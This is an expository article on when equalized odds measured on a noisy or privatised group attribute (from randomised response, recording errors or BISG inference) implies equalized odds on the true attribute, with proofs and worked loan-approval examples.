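# When equalized odds on a noisy group attribute guarantees equalized odds on the true one

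## Equalized odds and noisy group records

Equalized odds is a statistical fairness criterion for systems that classify people, such as a model that predicts which loan applicants will repay. A classifier meets the criterion when it makes errors at the same rates in every protected group, meaning every set of people who share an attribute such as race or sex. Checking this requires knowing each person's predicted outcome, actual outcome and group. Organisations often have no record of people's groups, or have records that are wrong for some people. Whether a check against faulty records supports any conclusion about the real groups can be answered fairly exactly using probability.

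### The criterion

Write Y for the true label (1 if the applicant would repay, 0 if not), Ŷ for the prediction (1 for approval), A for the protected group and X for everything else in the application, such as income and credit history. Two rates describe how the classifier treats a group. The true positive rate is the share of people with Y = 1 who receive Ŷ = 1: of the applicants who would repay, how many does the model approve? The false positive rate is the share of people with Y = 0 who receive Ŷ = 1. With two groups, equalized odds requires

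Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1,

where Pr(· | ·) is the probability of what stands before the bar given what stands after it. The line for y = 1 equalizes true positive rates and the line for y = 0 equalizes false positive rates.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced the criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* and gave it a more general form, in which Ŷ is independent of A given Y. An observer who knows whether an applicant would repay can't predict the decision any better by also learning the applicant's group. The two forms are equivalent for a yes-or-no prediction, because the probability that Ŷ = 1 determines the whole distribution of Ŷ within a label. The independence form also applies to numerical scores and to labels with many values.

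Because equalized odds compares groups given Y, a model may approve group 0 more often than group 1 if more of group 0 would repay, but it may not approve creditworthy members of group 0 at a higher rate than creditworthy members of group 1. A perfect predictor, Ŷ = Y, always passes, with a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in both groups. A model that approves everybody also passes, so Hardt and colleagues look for the most accurate predictor among those that pass. They also define a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which equalizes only the true positive rates.

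Demographic parity requires the same approval rate Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) in every group, regardless of the labels. If 70% of one group and 50% of another would repay, a perfect predictor violates demographic parity but satisfies equalized odds.

Few real classifiers satisfy equalized odds exactly, so auditors need a measure of how far one falls short. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, define the equalized odds gap as the largest difference between any two groups in either of the two rates. Computing it requires only Y, A and Ŷ, with no knowledge of X or of how the model works. Hardt and colleagues call criteria with this property oblivious. The property lets outsiders audit a model, but it also makes audits easy to get wrong, because an auditor can still compute the gap from a faulty copy of the A column, and the rates may well look equal.

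### Why the true attribute is missing

Leaving the group attribute A out of a model does not guarantee equalized odds, because other features often carry the same information (a postcode can be a good guide to race). Without A, an auditor also cannot tell whether the model satisfies equalized odds.

The law is one obstacle. In the United States, creditors generally may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, according to the FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, a manual from the federal agency that insures bank deposits. Exceptions include a lender's tests of its own compliance, but the largest is for mortgages. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5*, the consumer finance regulator's official commentary on the rule, lenders covered by the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act generally have to collect data on applicants' race, ethnicity and sex.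 A mortgage lender may therefore have data on race and sex that a credit card issuer generally may not ask for.

According to *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020), card issuers cannot ask about race but must show that their decisions do not discriminate. The paper's example is the Apple Card, a credit card from Apple and Goldman Sachs. Married couples complained publicly that spouses had received very different credit limits despite shared finances. To test its model for such differences, Apple would have had to guess gender from other data.

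European law instead restricts the use of sensitive data in general, with a narrow exception for fairness work. The General Data Protection Regulation limits the collection of data that reveal, for example, ethnic origin or religious belief. Under *Article 4a* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, providers of high-risk AI systems may exceptionally process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended this permission to organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems, under the same safeguards.

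Where it is legal to ask people which group they belong to, they may decline to answer. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) mentions job applicants who withhold their gender in fields dominated by the opposite gender because they fear discrimination. About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have given their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026). Those who answer are also self-selected. LinkedIn's team tried to correct for this statistically. The corrected estimates got the direction of bias right, but the team found their size hard to calibrate.

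Mozannar and colleagues prove that the rates among people who report their group approach the true rates as the sample grows, provided that, within each group and label, whether someone reports is independent of the prediction. An organisation with 6% coverage can seldom verify this condition, and may have too few people in the smaller groups to estimate their rates. It therefore uses a substitute for A, called the noisy attribute Z. This is a recorded group that may match the true one for most people but does not match it for everyone.

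### Noise by design: randomised response

Some noise is added deliberately. In randomised response, a person (or software acting for them) reports their true group with a known probability and otherwise reports one of the other groups, each equally likely. Nobody reading the record can be sure it is true, so the person can plausibly deny it. With thousands of records, though, an analyst can use the known probabilities to estimate how large each group is.

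Stanley Warner proposed the technique in 1965 to protect survey respondents. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) presents local differential privacy as its modern formalisation. A reporting method satisfies local differential privacy at level ε if, for every possible report z and every pair of true groups a and a′,

Pr(Z = z | A = a) ≤ e^ε × Pr(Z = z | A = a′).

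A member of one group is at most e^ε times as likely to produce any given report as a member of another. A small ε means strong privacy. The privacy is called "local" because each person's record is randomized before anyone pools the data. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh note that Google, Apple and Microsoft have all deployed systems of this type.

Randomised response over k groups reaches level ε with these probabilities:

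For a person whose true group is A = a, the noisy group Z equals a with probability e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1), and equals each of the other k − 1 groups with probability 1 / (e^ε + k − 1).

The first probability is exactly e^ε times the second, so the method uses the whole of the allowance. For two groups at ε = 1 the chance of a true report is 2.718 / 3.718, or 0.73, and 27% of records are wrong. At ε = 0 every report is equally likely whatever the truth, and Z is worthless. More groups mean more ways to be wrong at the same ε:

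| ε | True report, 2 groups | True report, 6 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 4.5 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The last row is close to current practice at LinkedIn, which applies randomised response to its survey answers with six categories and ε = 4.5, altering 5.26% of them. Osoba and colleagues concede that this is weak protection on its own, but their system also relies on encryption and on deleting individual records after use.

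The share of people in a recorded group who truly belong to it depends on the group's size as well as the accuracy of the reports. By Bayes' rule, a report multiplies the odds of membership by at most e^ε. Suppose that ε = 1, so each report has a 73% chance of being true, and that group 1 makes up 10% of the population. A record of "group 1" then raises the odds that someone belongs to group 1 from 1:9 to 2.718:9, a probability of 23%. The other 77% of the people recorded in group 1 are really from group 0. An audit over Z compares recorded groups, so their composition matters as much as the error rate.

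The draw in randomised response depends only on the true group, which is convenient because the errors then have no connection with a person's income, creditworthiness or any other feature.

### Errors in recording and reporting

Ordinary mistakes don't come with that guarantee. A clerk may tick the wrong box, an applicant may give a false answer, or a company may buy a dataset in which someone guessed each person's group. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) lists crowdsourced labels and third-party data among the likely sources of a corrupted attribute.

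With two groups, two probabilities describe the basic pattern of errors: the chance that a member of group 0 is recorded as group 1, and the chance of the reverse. In randomised response they are equal and the designer knows them. Here nobody chose them, so they have to be estimated, and they may be far apart. For example, applicants who expect discrimination have a reason to hide their group, while applicants from the other group don't. The chances may also vary with the label, or from person to person within a group. Awasthi and colleagues describe a standard assumption in crowdsourcing research that rules out variation within a group, namely that a worker's chance of error depends on the true answer and not on the particular item. For guesses at ethnicity from photographs, this would mean that every member of a group is equally easy to misjudge, which is hard to believe.

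### Inference from surname and address

An organisation that has no group records at all can compute some. The standard method in the United States for race and ethnicity is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which combines two public census tables. One gives the racial and ethnic make-up of the people who bear each common surname, and the other shows how each group is spread over small areas. BISG multiplies them:

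Pr(A = a | surname, area) is proportional to Pr(A = a | surname) × Pr(area | A = a),

scaled so that the probabilities sum to 1 over the groups. Suppose that 60% of the people with a certain surname belong to group 1 and 40% to group 0, and that a certain postal area is home to 1 in 10,000 members of group 1 and 3 in 10,000 members of group 0. The products stand at 0.6 to 1.2, so a resident with that surname belongs to group 1 with probability one third. The surname alone pointed the other way. The multiplication is valid only if surname and area are independent within each group, which Osoba and colleagues think is probably false in practice.

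BISG was first used in research on health disparities and is now also used in fair lending and in advertising, where Meta uses it to measure how its system delivers ads. It gives each person a probability of belonging to each group. An auditor can use these probabilities as weights, as LinkedIn does, or assign each person to the most probable group. Assigning people to groups produces a noisy attribute Z of the same form as a survey answer or a clerk's entry, but its errors depend on people's names and where they live, which may be related to what the classifier predicts.

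### A running example

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 loan applicants, half would repay (Y = 1) and half would default (Y = 0). Each combination of group (A = 0 or A = 1) and label contains 250 people. A classifier approves no one who would default, so its false positive rate is zero in both groups. Among those who would repay, it approves 80% of group 0 and 60% of group 1. The true positive rates differ by 0.2, so the classifier fails equalized odds. We call this difference, measured on the true groups, the true gap.

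The lender does not hold A. It holds Z, which is wrong for 20% of people, at random. Randomised response with two groups would produce this error rate at ε = 1.39. Awasthi and colleagues use a similar set-up as their simplest case, with a quarter of the population in each combination and every person's attribute flipped with the same probability. For the 500 applicants who would repay, the numbers are these:

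| True group | Would repay | Approved | Rejected | Recorded as Z = 0 | Recorded as Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 250 | 200 | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| A = 1 | 250 | 150 | 100 | 50 | 200 |

Here, "at random" means that within each row, the lender's records are wrong as often for approved applicants as for rejected ones. Four-fifths of the applicants recorded in each group actually belong to it, and one-fifth belong to the other group.

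An auditor working from the lender's files sees Y, Ŷ and Z for every applicant, but not A. The auditor can compute true and false positive rates for the two recorded groups, and the difference between the groups in each rate is the measured gap. Each recorded group contains members of both real groups, so this mixing might hide a disparity. If a classifier's measured gap is zero for both rates, are the rates also equal over A?

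## The condition under which fairness carries over

For records like the lender's, a classifier has equal rates over Z exactly when it has equal rates over A. This result depends on two conditions, one on how the errors in Z relate to the prediction and one on how much Z reveals about A. Both can fail in ordinary data. If either does, a classifier can have equal rates over Z while treating the real groups differently.

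### Measured rates are averages of true rates

Of the 500 applicants who would repay, 250 are recorded as group 0 (Z = 0). They consist of 200 true members of group 0, of whom 160 (80%) are approved, and 50 true members of group 1, of whom 30 (60%) are approved. The measured true positive rate for Z = 0 is therefore 190 / 250, or 0.76. The other 250 applicants are recorded as group 1. They consist of 50 true members of group 0, of whom 40 are approved, and 200 true members of group 1, of whom 120 are approved, so their measured rate is 160 / 250, or 0.64.

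The auditor sees a gap of 0.12 where the true gap is 0.2. Each measured rate is an average of the two true rates, weighted by who is actually in the recorded group:

0.76 = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6

0.64 = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6

This arithmetic assumes that group 0's approval rate of 80% applies equally to the members whom the lender recorded correctly and to those it recorded wrongly. The general form of the assumption is the independence condition, which requires Ŷ to be independent of Z given A and Y:

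Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Z = z, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) for every a, z and y.

The condition is that, among people with the same true group and the same label, the recorded group doesn't help predict the decision. The lender's random errors meet this condition.

Now fix a label y, and suppose that every true group and every noisy group contains some people with that label (otherwise some of the rates don't exist). The law of total probability splits each measured rate by true group:

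Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Z = z, Y = y) = Σₐ Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Z = z, Y = y) × Pr(A = a | Z = z, Y = y).

Under the independence condition, Z drops out of the first factor on the right. Write r(a) for the true rate of group a, m(z) for the measured rate of recorded group z, and M(z, a) for Pr(A = a | Z = z, Y = y). Then

m(z) = Σₐ M(z, a) × r(a), or in matrix form m = M r.

M is the posterior matrix for label y. It has a row for each noisy group and a column for each true group, and each row gives the proportions of the true groups within one noisy group. In the running example, the rows are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) for both labels.

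### The equivalence and its proof

For predictors that satisfy the independence condition, equalized odds over A implies equalized odds over Z. The converse holds for all of these predictors exactly when the posterior matrix has full column rank for each label.

Full column rank means that M v = 0 only if every entry of v is zero. Two different sets of true rates must then produce different measured rates, because otherwise their difference would be a non-zero v with M v = 0.

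Going from equalized odds on A to equalized odds on Z requires only that each row of M sums to one, which holds because everyone in a recorded group belongs to some true group. Each measured rate is a weighted average of the true rates, so if every true rate equals c, every measured rate does too. This requires no condition on the rank of M, and it holds even if the recorded groups carry no information about the true ones.

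For the converse, suppose every measured rate equals c, so M r = (c, …, c). Because the rows of M sum to one, M (c, …, c) = (c, …, c) as well. Subtracting gives M (r − c) = 0, where r − c is the vector of true rates with c subtracted from each. Since M has full column rank, r − c must be zero, so every true rate equals c. The same argument for the other label gives equalized odds over A.

The converse fails without full column rank. If the matrix M for some label lacks full column rank, then M v = 0 for some non-zero vector v. The entries of v can't all be equal, because M leaves a vector of equal entries unchanged. Let the true rates be r(a) = 0.5 + t × v(a), where t is positive and small enough to keep every rate between 0 and 1. The true rates then differ between groups, but every measured rate is 0.5. A predictor can achieve these rates by tossing a biased coin for each person. The bias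 depends on the person's true group and label but not on the record, so the predictor satisfies the independence condition.

The lender could not run such a lottery because it does not have A, but an ordinary classifier can produce the same rates if it uses features that differ between the groups. When the matrix lacks full column rank, a particular classifier may still be fair on both attributes, but fairness on the noisy attribute no longer guarantees fairness on the true one.

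An auditor who finds equal measured rates needs to know only that M has full column rank, not its entries, which involve A and may be hard to estimate. The argument also extends beyond yes-or-no predictions. For a credit score, any event, such as "the score is above 600", can replace "Ŷ = 1", and the same matrix connects the event's true and measured probabilities. A label with more than two values needs one matrix for each value.

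### Randomised response

In Proposition 1, Mozannar and colleagues show the equivalence for randomised response when the predictor is computed from X alone. The independence condition holds because the draw of the noisy group depends only on the true group.

The rank condition takes a short calculation. Let there be k groups, let π be the probability of a true report and let π̄ be the probability of each of the k − 1 false ones. Write p(a) for Pr(A = a | Y = y). By Bayes' rule,

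M(z, a) = Pr(Z = z | A = a) × p(a) / Pr(Z = z | Y = y),

where the first factor is π if z = a and π̄ otherwise. Suppose that M v = 0, and write S for the sum of p(a) × v(a) over all groups. Multiplying row z by its denominator and rearranging gives

(π − π̄) × p(z) × v(z) = −π̄ × S for every z.

Adding these k equations gives (π − π̄) × S = −k × π̄ × S, or (π + (k − 1) π̄) × S = 0. The factor in parentheses is the total probability of all reports, which is one, so S = 0. The equation for each z then reduces to (π − π̄) × p(z) × v(z) = 0. Since π exceeds π̄ whenever ε is above zero, every v(z) is zero, and the matrix has full column rank.

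Exact fairness therefore carries over to the real groups for any ε > 0. With six groups and ε = 1, only 35% of the reports are true, yet equal rates over the reports still imply equal rates over the real groups. Mozannar and colleagues stress that this holds for the population, not for a finite sample. If a classifier is only approximately fair, the gap measured over the reports is smaller than the true gap.

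The proposition also covers other criteria, including demographic parity and equal accuracy. It does not cover predictors that take Z as input, and the paper gives an example of one that is fair on the noisy attribute but unfair on the true one.

### Records that carry too little information

With two groups the rank condition reduces to a single inequality. Let α be the share of recorded group 1 that really belongs to group 0, and β the share of recorded group 0 that really belongs to group 1, both among people with label y. The rows of the posterior matrix are (1 − β, β) and (α, 1 − α), and subtracting the two measured rates gives

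measured gap = (1 − α − β) × true gap.

The multiplier is the shrinkage factor. In the running example α and β are both 0.2, so the factor is 0.6 and a true gap of 0.2 becomes a measured gap of 0.12. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) prove this relation for true positive rates and for demographic parity in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*. A zero measured gap implies a zero true gap unless α + β = 1.

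If α + β = 1, the two recorded groups have the same composition, and Z carries no information about A among people with that label. For example, if the lender had filled in the group column by flipping a coin, each recorded group would be half group 0 and half group 1, and both measured true positive rates would be 0.7. Every classifier that satisfies the independence condition passes an audit on such records. Awasthi and colleagues note that a classifier "appears to be totally fair" when the flip probability is one half.

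Records that are wrong more than half the time still reveal more about the true group than a coin flip would. If the lender's column is wrong for 80% of people, the rows of the posterior matrix swap places, the measured rates become 0.64 and 0.76, and the shrinkage factor is −0.6. An auditor who trusted the column would name the wrong group as the disadvantaged one, but the measured gap would still be zero only if the true gap were zero. Lamy and colleagues handle this case by swapping the names of the two recorded groups.

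Chen, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *When Fairness Meets Privacy*, state the inequality in another form. Their method uses a small set of correct group records to repair a larger noisy set, and then trains a classifier on both. For the repaired attribute Z they require

Pr(A = 1 | Z = 1, Y = 1) ≠ Pr(A = 1 | Z = 0, Y = 1),

which is the same as α + β ≠ 1 at Y = 1. Together with independence at Y = 1 and training that reaches its optimum, this gives equal opportunity on the true attribute. Equalized odds needs the inequality at Y = 0 as well, and a dataset may satisfy it for only one label. If a lender recorded groups carefully for borrowers who repaid and at random for those who defaulted, equal true positive rates would carry over to the real groups and equal false positive rates would not.

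With more than two groups, records can be informative about A and still fail. A matrix can't have full column rank with fewer rows than columns, so Z needs at least as many values as there are true groups. Take three true groups and a two-valued Z, and suppose that the posterior rows for people who would repay are (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The true positive rates are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5. With 200 people in each recorded group, the counts are:

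| True group | True positive rate | Recorded as Z = 0 | of whom approved | Recorded as Z = 1 | of whom approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0.7 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 70 |
| A = 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 80 | 40 |
| A = 2 | 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | | 200 | 120 | 200 | 120 |

Both measured rates are 0.6. The recorded groups differ only in their mix of groups 1 and 2, which have the same true rate. In the proof's terms, v = (1, −1, −1) satisfies M v = 0, and the true rates are 0.6 + 0.1v.

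A violation of equalized odds can stay hidden even when every record is accurate. Suppose a lender correctly records whether each applicant belongs to group 0, but combines groups 1 and 2 as "other". If the true positive rates for groups 0, 1 and 2 are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, and groups 1 and 2 are equally large among those who would repay, both measured rates are 0.6. Adding a third value to the records does not help if clerks guess between groups 1 and 2, because two rows of the matrix are then identical. The records can have more values than there are true groups. With two true groups and a Z that can be "group 0", "group 1" or "declined to answer", the matrix has three rows and two columns, and it has full column rank as long as at least two of its rows differ.

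An organisation can check the rank condition if it knows how often its records give the wrong group for members of each group, even if it doesn't know how large the groups are. The posterior matrix has the same rank as the table of error probabilities Pr(Z = z | A = a, Y = y), because each can be obtained from the other by transposing it and multiplying its rows and columns by positive numbers. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) sets a similar requirement for models that guess people's groups, which is that the table of the models' error probabilities must be invertible.

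### Why the condition includes the label

The independence condition compares people who share both a true group and a label. A simpler condition that compares people who share only a true group is right for demographic parity, which ignores labels, but wrong for equalized odds. The two conditions differ when people's labels affect how accurately the lender records their groups.

Suppose group 0 contains 300 applicants who would repay and 200 who would default, and group 1 contains 200 who would repay and 300 who would default. A classifier approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default, in both groups and regardless of the record. It satisfies equalized odds over A but violates demographic parity, because its overall approval rate is 56% in group 0 and 44% in group 1.

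Now let the lender record 100 of the 300 creditworthy members of group 0 as group 1, and everyone else correctly:

| | Would repay | Would default | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 300 | 200 | 280 | 56% |
| A = 1 | 200 | 300 | 220 | 44% |
| Z = 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| Z = 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 50% |

The classifier appears to satisfy demographic parity on the records, although the true approval rates differ by 12 percentage points. Equalized odds, however, carries over from the records to A. Within each label, the classifier treats misrecorded people like everyone else in their true group, so the independence condition holds. The posterior rows are (1, 0) and (1/3, 2/3) for those who would repay, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) for those who would default. Both matrices have full column rank, so any classifier that satisfies the independence condition and has equal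 rates over these records also has equal rates over A.

Independence fails without conditioning on Y. Every member of group 0 recorded as group 1 is creditworthy, and the classifier approves creditworthy people more often. The recorded group therefore helps predict the decision for someone known to be in group 0, unless we also know whether that person would repay. Awasthi and colleagues also condition on the label in their analysis of post-processing, and they let the error probabilities depend on the label.

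Randomised response avoids the issue because its errors depend on neither X nor Y, which is why Mozannar and colleagues can prove the equivalence for demographic parity and equalized odds together. Even so, each label usually needs its own posterior matrix, because the mix of groups may differ between labels. For example, if the lender had recorded the wrong group for a random 20% of people in the table above, then among those recorded as group 0, 86% of people who would repay would truly belong to the group, compared with 73% of those who would default. Lamy and colleagues likewise show that only the values of α and β among people with Y = 1 matter for true positive rates, and they suggest estimating these directly from those people's data.

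### When the errors are related to the prediction

Suppose the lender's records are still wrong for 20% of each group, but the classifier no longer treats misrecorded people like the rest of their group. The next table compares two classifiers on the 500 applicants who would repay.

| True group | Recorded as | Applicants | Approved by the unfair classifier | Approved by the fair classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
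| A = 0 | Z = 0 | 200 | 155 | 135 |
| A = 0 | Z = 1 | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| A = 1 | Z = 0 | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| A = 1 | Z = 1 | 200 | 130 | 135 |

The unfair classifier has the same true positive rates as the one in the running example, 0.8 for group 0 and 0.6 for group 1. The fair classifier approves 70% of each group. Both approve 175 of the 250 people in each recorded group, so the measured gap is zero. Both also violate the independence condition. For instance, the fair classifier approves 80% of the misrecorded members of each group and 67.5% of the others. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for fairness to carry over.

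For two groups and a two-valued Z, covariance gives the exact condition. The covariance of two variables is Cov(U, V) = E[UV] − E[U] × E[V], where E is the average. For variables that take only 0 and 1, it is positive when both equal 1 more often than they would if they were independent. Every probability and average below is over people with the same fixed label y. In this derivation, a gap is the rate for group 1 minus the rate for group 0.

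First, a gap is a covariance in disguise. Let q be the share of people with Z = 1. Then E[ŶZ] = q × m(1) and E[Ŷ] = q × m(1) + (1 − q) × m(0), and so

Cov(Ŷ, Z) = q (1 − q) × measured gap.

The law of total covariance then splits this quantity into a part within the true groups and a part between them:

Cov(Ŷ, Z) = E[Cov(Ŷ, Z | A)] + Cov(E[Ŷ | A], E[Z | A]).

Call the within-group part K. To find it, compute the covariance of Ŷ and Z separately inside each true group and average the results, weighted by the size of the groups. In the between-group part, E[Ŷ | A] is the true rate of a person's group, and moving from group 0 to group 1 changes it by the true gap. The same move changes E[Z | A] by J, the difference between the two groups in the chance of being recorded as group 1. With p for the share of people in group 1, the between-group part is p (1 − p) × J × true gap. Altogether,

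q (1 − q) × measured gap = K + p (1 − p) × J × true gap.

Z is informative when J is nonzero, which for two groups is equivalent to the rank condition. If Z is informative and the measured gap is zero, the true gap is zero if and only if K is zero. The independence condition makes K zero by making the covariance zero within each group. K can also be zero when a positive covariance in one group cancels a negative covariance in the other.

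For the fair classifier, the covariance of Ŷ and Z is 40/250 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.02 in group 0 and 135/250 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.02 in group 1. The groups are equally large, so K is zero. For the unfair classifier, the two covariances are 0.02 and 0.04, and K is 0.03. The between-group part is 0.25 × 0.6 × (−0.2) = −0.03, which cancels K and hides the true gap.

With more than two groups, the same calculation applies to each noisy value z, with Z replaced by an indicator that equals 1 when Z = z. If the posterior matrix has full column rank and the measured rates are equal, the true rates are equal exactly when the average within-group covariance is zero for every z.

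Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, prove a more general identity. They use an estimated probability of group membership, such as one from BISG, instead of a recorded group, and they allow any conditioning event. When the estimate takes only two values and the event is Y = y, their identity becomes the equation above.

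Zhu and colleagues relate true and measured rates without assuming independence, by using the error probabilities among people who received a given prediction. Their relation helps locate the step that fails in the original proof. For approvals within a label, the measured rates are still a matrix times the true rates, but the entries now depend on how often the lender misrecords the group of approved applicants. For the unfair classifier, the rows sum to 0.91 and 1.09 rather than 1, so the measured rates are no longer averages of the true ones, and equal true rates would no longer produce equal measured rates.

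Guessing a person's group from the same feature used for the prediction can cause this failure. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups and a single feature X between 0 and 1. In group 1, 80% of people have X spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the other 20% have X above 0.75. In group 0, 60% have X between 0.5 and 0.75, and the other 40% have X above 0.75. The best guess is therefore group 1 if X is at most 0.5 and group 0 otherwise. The predictor adds 0.3 to X for people it guesses to be in group 1 and subtracts 0.2 for the rest, so that scores have the same distribution in both guessed groups. Half of each guessed group scores below 0.55, but in the true groups the shares are 40% for group 1 and 60% for group 0.

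Their example concerns demographic parity, but the same arithmetic applies within a single label. The guess is right for everyone it places in group 1 and for five-sixths of those it places in group 0, so the rank condition holds easily. Independence fails because the misplaced members of group 1 all have high values of X: none is below 0.55, whereas half of the correctly placed members are. The within-group part of the covariance is 0.04 and the between-group part is −0.04. Generali Lince and colleagues regard it as folklore that fairness on a guessed attribute does not imply fairness on the true one, but could find no precise earlier reference.

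An auditor cannot detect such a cancellation from Y, Ŷ and Z. The fair and unfair classifiers in the table above produce the same counts of approvals and rejections in each recorded group, and the records have the same error rate in both cases, so only the A column distinguishes them. Elzayn and colleagues therefore assume that the true group is known for a small part of the data and estimate the within-group covariance there.

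## Leaving the noisy attribute out of the predictor

An auditor cannot verify the independence condition from Y, Ŷ and Z, so they can be confident in it only if they know how the records arose and which inputs the classifier uses. If the records come from randomised response, any classifier that does not use Z meets the condition.

### Why omission works under randomised response

In randomised response, as Mozannar and colleagues model it, the features and the label add nothing to what the true group reveals about the record:

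Pr(Z = z | A = a, X = x, Y = y) = Pr(Z = z | A = a).

Now take a predictor Ŷ = h(X), where h is a fixed rule that turns features into a decision. To find the share of people with A = a and Y = y who are both approved and recorded as z, add up over all the feature values x that h approves:

Pr(Ŷ = 1, Z = z | A = a, Y = y) = Σₓ Pr(X = x | A = a, Y = y) × Pr(Z = z | A = a, X = x, Y = y).

By the first equation, the last factor is the same for every x, so we can take it out of the sum. The remaining sum is the approval rate Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y). The joint probability is therefore the product of the two separate probabilities, which is the independence condition.

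The condition holds because the predictor omits Z and the noise is independent of X and Y given A. Without Z as an input, a record can be related to a decision only through X, and X carries no information about the errors once A is known. The condition can fail if the predictor uses Z, even when the noise is perfectly random, or if the errors are related to the features, even when the predictor omits Z.

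Z needs to be left out only at prediction time. The developer may still use it in training, for example to search for a rule with equal rates across the recorded groups, because a new applicant's recorded group still has no effect on the decision about them. Lamy and colleagues set up their method this way and note that the law often bars classifiers from using the protected attribute at prediction time anyway. The argument is weaker for people in the training data, since the algorithm chose h partly based on their records. An audit should therefore use records that were not used in training.

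The features X may include close substitutes for the group, such as a postcode, because the condition compares people within the same true group. But the proof no longer applies if X includes anything that the recorded group Z influenced. For example, if a lender sends a special offer to everyone recorded as group 1 and later uses "responded to an offer" as a feature, the classifier depends indirectly on Z.

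A predictor can use Z and still satisfy the independence condition, but Mozannar and colleagues write that it is "unclear" how to ensure this other than by ignoring Z at prediction time. One obstacle is that the condition concerns people who share a true group, so enforcing it directly during training would require the true attribute A, which the lender lacks.

### Which errors are harmless

The proof requires only that Z be independent of X given A and Y, which is a weaker condition than randomised response provides. This condition is also necessary for the guarantee to cover every possible rule h. For any set of feature values, some rule approves exactly the people with those values, and the independence condition for that rule requires that having those values be independent of Z given A and Y.

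| How the errors arise | Is omitting Z enough? |
|---|---|
| Randomised response | Yes, by design |
| The chance of error depends only on A and Y | Yes |
| The chance of error varies with features the predictor does not use | Only if those features are independent of the ones it does use, given A and Y |
| The chance of error varies with features the predictor uses | No, except by luck |
| The decision affects the record | No |

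Errors that depend only on A and Y can be far more common in some groups or labels than in others, but everyone with the same group and label must have the same chance of being misrecorded. Lamy and colleagues make a similar assumption in their noise model, where the people wrongly recorded in a group are a representative sample of the group they really belong to. Their example of survey respondents who conceal their group for fear of discrimination may not fit this assumption, because that fear may depend on age, neighbourhood or a history of refusals, all of which a credit model may use.

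Awasthi and colleagues illustrate the third row with a classifier that scores job applicants by their grades, while a separate model predicts their gender from their height. The gender predictions are often wrong, but the errors probably have little to do with grades.

In the last row, the errors are related to the prediction even if the predictor uses only X. This can happen when staff fill in the group column after the decision. Awasthi and colleagues construct an example with true positive rates of 0.65 for group 0 and 0.6 for group 1. Among the members of group 0 who deserve approval but don't get it, 15% are recorded as group 1, and all other records are correct. The measured rates are then 0.69 and 0.57, so a true gap of 0.05 appears as 0.12.

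Errors in the recorded group can depend on features and still barely violate the independence condition. Awasthi and colleagues also used scores from COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, and switched the recorded group of everyone whose score was close to the cut-off. The condition nearly held, presumably because the switches affected people on both sides of the cut-off. When they switched records only for people whom the tool had misclassified, the condition clearly failed.

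### A classifier that never reads Z and only looks fair

Suppose that the lender takes applications online and in branches. The online form has group 0 preselected and nobody changes it, while branch staff ask every applicant and write down the right answer. Everyone in group 0 then has a correct record. Half of group 1 applies online, and the lender records all of these people as group 0. Call applying online feature W. The classifier uses W along with other features, but it never reads Z. For the 500 applicants who would repay, the numbers are:

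| True group | Recorded as | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | Z = 0 | 250 | 175 | 0.7 |
| A = 1, with W | Z = 0 | 125 | 50 | 0.4 |
| A = 1, without W | Z = 1 | 125 | 75 | 0.6 |

Recorded group 0 has 375 members, of whom 225 are approved, and recorded group 1 has 125 members, of whom 75 are approved, so both measured rates are 0.6. The true rates are 0.7 for group 0 and 0.5 (125 of 250) for group 1.

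The form records the members of group 1 whom the classifier treats worst as group 0. This raises the measured rate of group 1 by 0.1 and lowers that of group 0 by the same amount. The rank condition holds, since the rows of the posterior matrix, (2/3, 1/3) and (0, 1), are linearly independent. If the form had instead misrecorded a random half of group 1, the measured rates would have been 0.63 and 0.5, and the auditor would have seen a gap.

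The same form can also make equal approval rates look unequal. Suppose the classifier approves 60% of the online applicants in group 1, 80% of the branch applicants in group 1 and 70% of group 0. Both groups have a true approval rate of 0.7, but the measured rates are 0.67 and 0.8.

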